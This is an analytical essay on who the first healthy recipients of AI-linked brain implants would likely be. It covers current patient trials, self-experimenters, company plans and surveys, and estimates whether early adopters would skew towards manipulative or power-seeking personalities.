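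History has examples of people with very great power, but none of them were appointed at random. Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, which suggests that character matters even at the top of a dictatorship. But Gorbachev came to power more than thirty years after Stalin's death, in a much less violent political system, which may explain some of the difference between them. Althaus and Baumann also admit that journalists and historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who turned out to be destructive. And lawless conditions favour people who are willing to murder and betray, so the worst people may get power when there is least to restrain them.

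## Who would receive the first elective brain implants linked to AI

As of December 2026, no company has announced a brain implant in a healthy person who wanted to enhance their mind. Today's recipients are patients whom doctors accepted because they had lost movement or speech or already needed brain surgery. There are therefore almost no cases against which to test Premise 1, that the first elective users will be self-selected. The best evidence comes from these patients, a few researchers who experimented on themselves, and the companies' plans.

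### The patients who have implants now

| Developer | Recipients | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 | People with paralysis, mainly from spinal cord injury or ALS |
| Synchron | 10 with the first-generation device | People with severe paralysis |
| Paradromics | First long-term recipient in June 2026 | A woman in her 60s with motor neuron disease |
| Precision Neuroscience | More than 50, all temporary | Patients having brain surgery for another reason |
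| Neuracle (China) | 32 in tests, then commercial patients from 2026 | People whose spinal cord injuries affect their hands |

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, threads electrodes into the brain. It had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* gives the company's later figure of more than 30. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, may be eligible.

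Synchron's surgeons reach the brain through a vein in the neck, so they don't have to open the skull. MedTech Dive reported that six of the ten patients with the device had received it in an American trial, and the other four were in Australia. In November 2026 Synchron stopped enrolling patients in a trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with an internal wire, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company said it had found no danger to patients.

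Precision's patients had to agree to much less. They were already going to have their skulls opened, for instance to remove a tumour, according to WVU Medicine, a hospital system that works with the company. Surgeons then lay a thin film of electrodes on the brain, and the FDA allows it to stay there for up to 30 days. G-MedTech's *Precision Neuroscience Demonstrates First High-Bandwidth Brain-Computer Interface Without Open Surgery* puts the number of patients at more than 50. The first patient under the 30-day permission was a 38-year-old woman, according to Mount Sinai's *Using a Brain-Computer Interface Device for Postoperative Brain Mapping and Testing*. None of these people chose brain surgery to get a BCI, so we can learn very little from them about who would.

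China has gone furthest towards the ordinary sale of brain implants. Its regulator approved Neuracle's NEO implant on 13 March 2026, as Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* reports. NEO rests on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* notes that it is only for people with spinal cord injuries who still have some use of their upper arms. The first commercial patient had lost the use of a hand in a car accident ten years earlier, according to The Next Web's *China just put its first commercial brain implant into a patient*.

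Medical criteria don't remove self-selection, because eligible patients still decide whether to volunteer. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. A friend rang him about the trial, and he hesitated at first. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Arbaugh wasn't very worried about the surgery, except about how his mother would feel if it went wrong. He wanted to use a computer easily again, hoped to help other people and loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. A healthy volunteer might also want to help people or become a cyborg, but wouldn't have the best reason for accepting the risk, which is to regain easy use of a computer.

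A healthy volunteer also couldn't find out how large the risk is. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews the safety evidence and describes small groups of patients, some of whom appear in more than one study, and incomplete long-term follow-up. WIRED's *China Approves the First Brain Chips for Sale* (2026) reported that the NEO implant had no adverse side effects in 32 people over 18 months. But if the true rate of a complication were 9%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 32 people. With so little data, volunteers can easily persuade themselves that an implant is safe.

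### Healthy people who experimented on themselves

A few healthy people have had electrodes implanted without waiting for a company to offer them. In 2002 Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, had surgeons connect an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his left arm, which risked damage to his hand but not to his brain. He used the nerve's signals to control a robotic hand over the internet. His wife also had electrodes placed in her arm, and the couple sent simple signals between their nervous systems.

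Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist, took a much larger risk. He had developed an early implant that let a paralysed person move a cursor. After his later research ran into obstacles, he paid to have electrodes put into his own brain, according to Digital Trends' *Healthy neurologist pays for brain electrode implant in controversial self experiment*. A surgeon in Belize did the operation in 2014, and Kennedy temporarily lost the ability to speak.

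In 2023, Michael Raduga, a Russian who wanted to test brain stimulation during lucid dreams, opened his own skull and implanted an electrode. Kalinga TV's *Man drills into his skull to install chip* quotes his account and reports that he later went to hospital after losing a lot of blood.

These cases show that some healthy people will accept a brain implant at great personal risk, and one of them found a surgeon abroad to do it. All three men gave research as their reason, and none gained any obvious power over others. But they may differ from people who would buy a finished product, and journalists are more likely to hear about a dramatic experiment than a quiet one.

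Three people are also far too few to reveal a skew in personality, even if someone had tested them. The earlier calculation put 6.8% of the most willing 1% of adults more than 2 SD above average in Machiavellianism. If the same share of pioneers were that extreme, a group of three would still include none of them about 81% of the time, compared with 93% if there were no skew.

### Plans for healthy users

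Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, has said he expects an "otherwise healthy" person to receive the company's implant within a few years, and IBTimes UK gives the target as 2030. *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, a Current Affairs opinion piece that opposes the idea, quotes Seo suggesting that such a person might, for example, communicate with an AI model by imagining words instead of typing or saying them.

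Neuralink's plans for investors were more medical. Quartz's *Elon Musk's Neuralink predicts 20,000 brain-chip implants a year by 2031* reports that the company expected about $1 billion in annual revenue from those implants, or roughly $50,000 each. Health Tech World's *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031* lists three planned devices: one for communication, one for blindness, and one for tremors and Parkinson's disease. The target of 20,000 a year looks very ambitious, because Neuralink added only about 20 implant recipients in the fourteen months to November 2026.

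Merge Labs has a more explicit interest in healthy users. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has invested in it. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes a plan to read brain activity with ultrasound, helped by proteins that make neurons easier to detect. The company intends to start with patients and eventually make a device that as many people as possible can use. But its research is at an early stage. Getting the proteins into neurons would probably require gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

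Other companies want to avoid surgery. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil is advising Subsense, which is working on a brain interface that uses inhaled nanoparticles. If a device like that worked and was safe, its first users wouldn't need to be especially tolerant of risk, and there would probably be more of them. By the earlier formula, if the keenest 5% of adults bought one and willingness correlated at 0.20 with Machiavellianism, the buyers would average 0.41 SD above the population on that trait, less than half the figure for the clinic's ten keenest volunteers.

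The Next Web reports that Inbrain, a rival of Neuralink, has vowed never to take its implants beyond healthcare, which would rule out selling them to healthy people.

### What technology leaders have said

Musk said in 2022 that he was willing to have a Neuralink implant once human testing began (Bove, *Elon Musk says he will test out his own brain implant*, 2022). Human testing began in 2024, but the FDA has allowed it only in patients with severe neurological conditions. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that he and his colleagues were designing something they would want to use themselves. They want it to be much less invasive than existing implants, so his statement doesn't mean they would accept open brain surgery.

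Several leaders see brain-computer interfaces as a way to keep up with AI or make better use of it. Alex Blania, another co-founder of Merge Labs, considers such a device as important as artificial general intelligence because it would help people benefit from very capable systems. OpenAI expects these interfaces to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, calls its work a "conduit between human intention and AI".

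All of these people describe products they or their companies hope will succeed. Their remarks are good evidence of what the industry wants to build, but weak evidence of who would have the operation. The remarks are also no basis for judging anyone's personality, since a person might want an implant out of curiosity, ambition or a wish to help patients.

If the head of a large AI company received the first implant, it would add to the power he already had from controlling money, staff and powerful AI systems. The effect on everyone else might therefore depend much more on his existing position than on whether early users as a group had unusual personalities.

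### How many people say they would accept one

In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults, published in 2022, 20% said they would want a computer chip in their brain to process information faster and more accurately, and 78% said they would not. Widespread use would be good for society according to 13%, and bad according to 56%. A similar share of the newer Graz sample, 23%, at least leaned towards having an implant, though the two surveys described it differently.

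Pew didn't measure dark traits, so its survey can't show whether the willing fifth are more manipulative than other Americans. If willingness correlated with Machiavellianism at 0.20, as it did in Graz, they would average only 0.28 standard deviations above the population on that trait. But 20% of American adults is more than 50 million people, and a company might operate on only a few hundred healthy customers in its first year. Those customers could differ from the public much more than the willing fifth do.

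Because so many people oppose elective brain implants, people who mainly want prestige might avoid them, while people who want a private advantage could keep theirs secret.

### Enhancing people to deal with AI

Some people who fear advanced AI want to enhance humans to reduce that danger, rather than to give customers a personal advantage. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the world should stop trying to build superhuman AI. They suggest that humans with enhanced intelligence might be able to work out how to build it safely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at the institute, includes brain implants in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), but he has mainly advocated genetic methods applied before birth.

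One argument for enhancing people instead of building smarter machines is that an enhanced person starts out with human motives, whereas nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI motives that people could trust. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of alien goals, but dictators have human motives too, so an enhancement project would still need some way to choose people of good character. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argued that an uploaded research team would have to be trustworthy.

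Careful selection could make a large difference. Suppose 200 people apply for ten places and, like the most willing 1% in the earlier example, average 0.53 SD above the population mean in Machiavellianism. The project chooses the ten who do best on an assessment of character. If the assessment correlates at 0.4 with how unmanipulative applicants are, the ten will average about 0.28 SD below the population mean. If the correlation is only 0.1, perhaps because manipulative applicants know how to answer, the ten will still average about 0.33 SD above the population mean.

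The project's leaders would also have to want people of good character. They might care more about intelligence or loyalty, and the most loyal researcher may not be the most likely to object when the project does something dangerous.

The genetic methods that Benson-Tilsen favours change the problem, because the parents volunteer rather than the person who is enhanced. If both parents were 0.53 SD above average in Machiavellianism, and genes with additive effects accounted for 30% of the variation in the trait, their children would be expected to average about 0.16 SD above the population, leaving aside any effect of upbringing. The children would also need about twenty years to grow up, so these methods are a poor solution for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

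### Routes to the first elective users

The present medical trials could lead to elective use in several ways, and each would produce a different first group.

| Route | Who decides | Likely skew | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension from patients | Doctors, then patients | Depends mainly on who becomes ill or injured | Current trials |
| Purchase | The buyer | Richer, keener on technology, perhaps more Machiavellian | Surveys of willingness |
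| Self-experiment | The developer | More risk tolerant and more confident in the device | A few known cases |
| Invitation | The project's leaders | Could run in either direction | Screened kidney donors, a loose comparison |
| Employer or state programme | The institution | Reflects who joined the institution and whom it picks | Studies of applicants for public jobs |

Companies are already connecting patients' implants to AI, and software improvements could eventually let some of these patients do things that healthy people can't. The first enhanced people might then be patients who volunteered for a treatment.

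Disabled recipients' personalities would partly reflect how they became disabled. Spinal cord injuries, for example, happen mostly to men. If men made up 80% of a group and resembled the men in the Slovak study of dark traits, the group would average about 0.24 SD above the population in psychopathy, for reasons unrelated to a desire for enhancement. Diseases such as ALS seldom result from a person's own risk-taking, so they should skew the group less towards adventurous people.

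A company might first offer implants to people with complete paralysis, then to people with weak hands, and later to people who only want to type faster. In the United States, doctors may also legally use an approved device for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved. So once the FDA had approved an implant for ALS, a healthy person might need only a willing surgeon and enough money to get one.

The worry that power-seeking and risk-tolerant people would volunteer first applies most to implants that anyone can buy, because nobody has to judge whether the buyer deserves one. A price of $50,000, the figure implied by Neuralink's investor plan, would exclude most people but not most wealthy professionals. In Pew's earlier survey on new products, people with high incomes were more often keen early adopters. The evidence on Machiavellianism comes only from questionnaires, so a skew towards wealth is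 much more certain than a skew towards bad character.

Developers who experiment on themselves would probably be unusually risk tolerant. They might also know more about the dangers than any customer. But a person who has spent twenty years on a device has strong reasons to believe in it, and may be too optimistic as a result. Kennedy and Raduga were both willing to take risks, but neither case shows that self-experimenters want power.

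The calculation for a research project shows that inviting people could produce a better group than the general population. The closest real example is perhaps the screened kidney donors, who had low psychopathy scores. But they had volunteered to help a stranger, so their scores don't show that screening would work on people who wanted an advantage.

If an employer or a state assigned implants, as an air force might to its pilots, the recipients' willingness would hardly matter. Pilots already differ from the public, though, because they chose to fly and the air force chose them. If the air force asked for volunteers, ambitious pilots might come forward to improve their chances of promotion. Hanna and Wang's dice experiment in India and a similar one in Denmark suggest that the skew among recipients would depend heavily on what the institution rewards.

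No government appears to have announced a programme to put BCIs into healthy workers or soldiers. The Next Web reports that China has made BCIs a strategic industry and wants two or three world-leading companies by 2030, but so far its approved implant is for patients, and the devices it hopes to sell to the mass market are headsets. If a state did enhance its own staff, the main danger might come from the state's aims, since even a good soldier could be ordered to use the implant against peaceful protesters.

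### What an implant would add to a screen

Premise 5 requires an implant to give its user real power that others lack. A patient can gain a great deal from one. In *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, Constantin (2026) reports on a man with ALS who used a speech implant independently for two years and was able to work full time. But a healthy person can already speak, so the same device would give them little that a microphone doesn't.

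A healthy person can also use a powerful AI system through a screen. The implant would help mainly by letting him give instructions faster. Let f be the share of his working time that he spends giving instructions, and k the number of times faster the implant makes that part. His overall speed-up is

S = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If an ambitious professional spends 20% of his time giving instructions and the implant makes this three times as fast, he works about 1.15 times as fast overall. Even if giving instructions took no time, he would work only 1.25 times as fast. If he spent half his time on instructions, tripling their speed would make him 1.5 times as fast. These gains would be valuable to him, but they would hardly be enough for him to dominate a country.

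The gain could shrink as AI improves. Faster communication would help a person who has to correct a chatbot every minute, but someone who can give an AI agent a single instruction and leave it to work all day spends little time communicating with it. Reading and judging the results may take longer than giving the instruction, and an implant that only detects what the user wants to say wouldn't speed that up.

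Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines a larger benefit. In one scenario, a researcher looks over an AI agent's work and is briefly confused by a graph. A device turns the confusion into a request for clearer labels, and another agent makes the change without the researcher putting the thought into words. This would save the effort of deciding what to ask for and the time needed to say it, and it might let one person supervise many more agents.

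Bashkansky's company, Conduit, wants to let people communicate with AI by thought using a headband instead of an implant. If it succeeds, a healthy person would have little reason to have surgery, and the headband might spread too quickly to give its first users much of an advantage. If headbands can't read thoughts well enough, implants would be more appealing. Bashkansky predicts that thoughts will become the main way people communicate with their AIs within a couple of years, but developers are often too optimistic about when their technology will arrive.

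Secrecy could matter more than speed. A negotiator can't easily type a question to an AI without the other side noticing. With an implant, he could silently ask whether a claim was true or how to exploit a weakness in the other side's position. Anna, the patient manipulator, would find that more useful than a 15% gain in office work. But most current BCIs only read from the brain, so the answer would have to reach her through something like a hidden earpiece or smart glasses.

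A device that sent complex information into the brain would be a bigger change. Neuralink's planned implant for blindness would stimulate the part of the brain that handles vision, and Musk has suggested that it might eventually give people superhuman sight. But restoring some vision to a blind person is very different from making a healthy person wiser or giving them an AI's knowledge. None of the trials in the table has shown that an implant can make a healthy person more intelligent.

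For now, access to AI is a bigger source of unequal power than the way people communicate with it. An executive with a keyboard, an unreleased model and thousands of AI agents could do far more than someone with an implant who used a public chatbot. The implant's maker might also gain power, because it would control the software between the user's brain and the AI. Users who depended on that software could become easier to influence.
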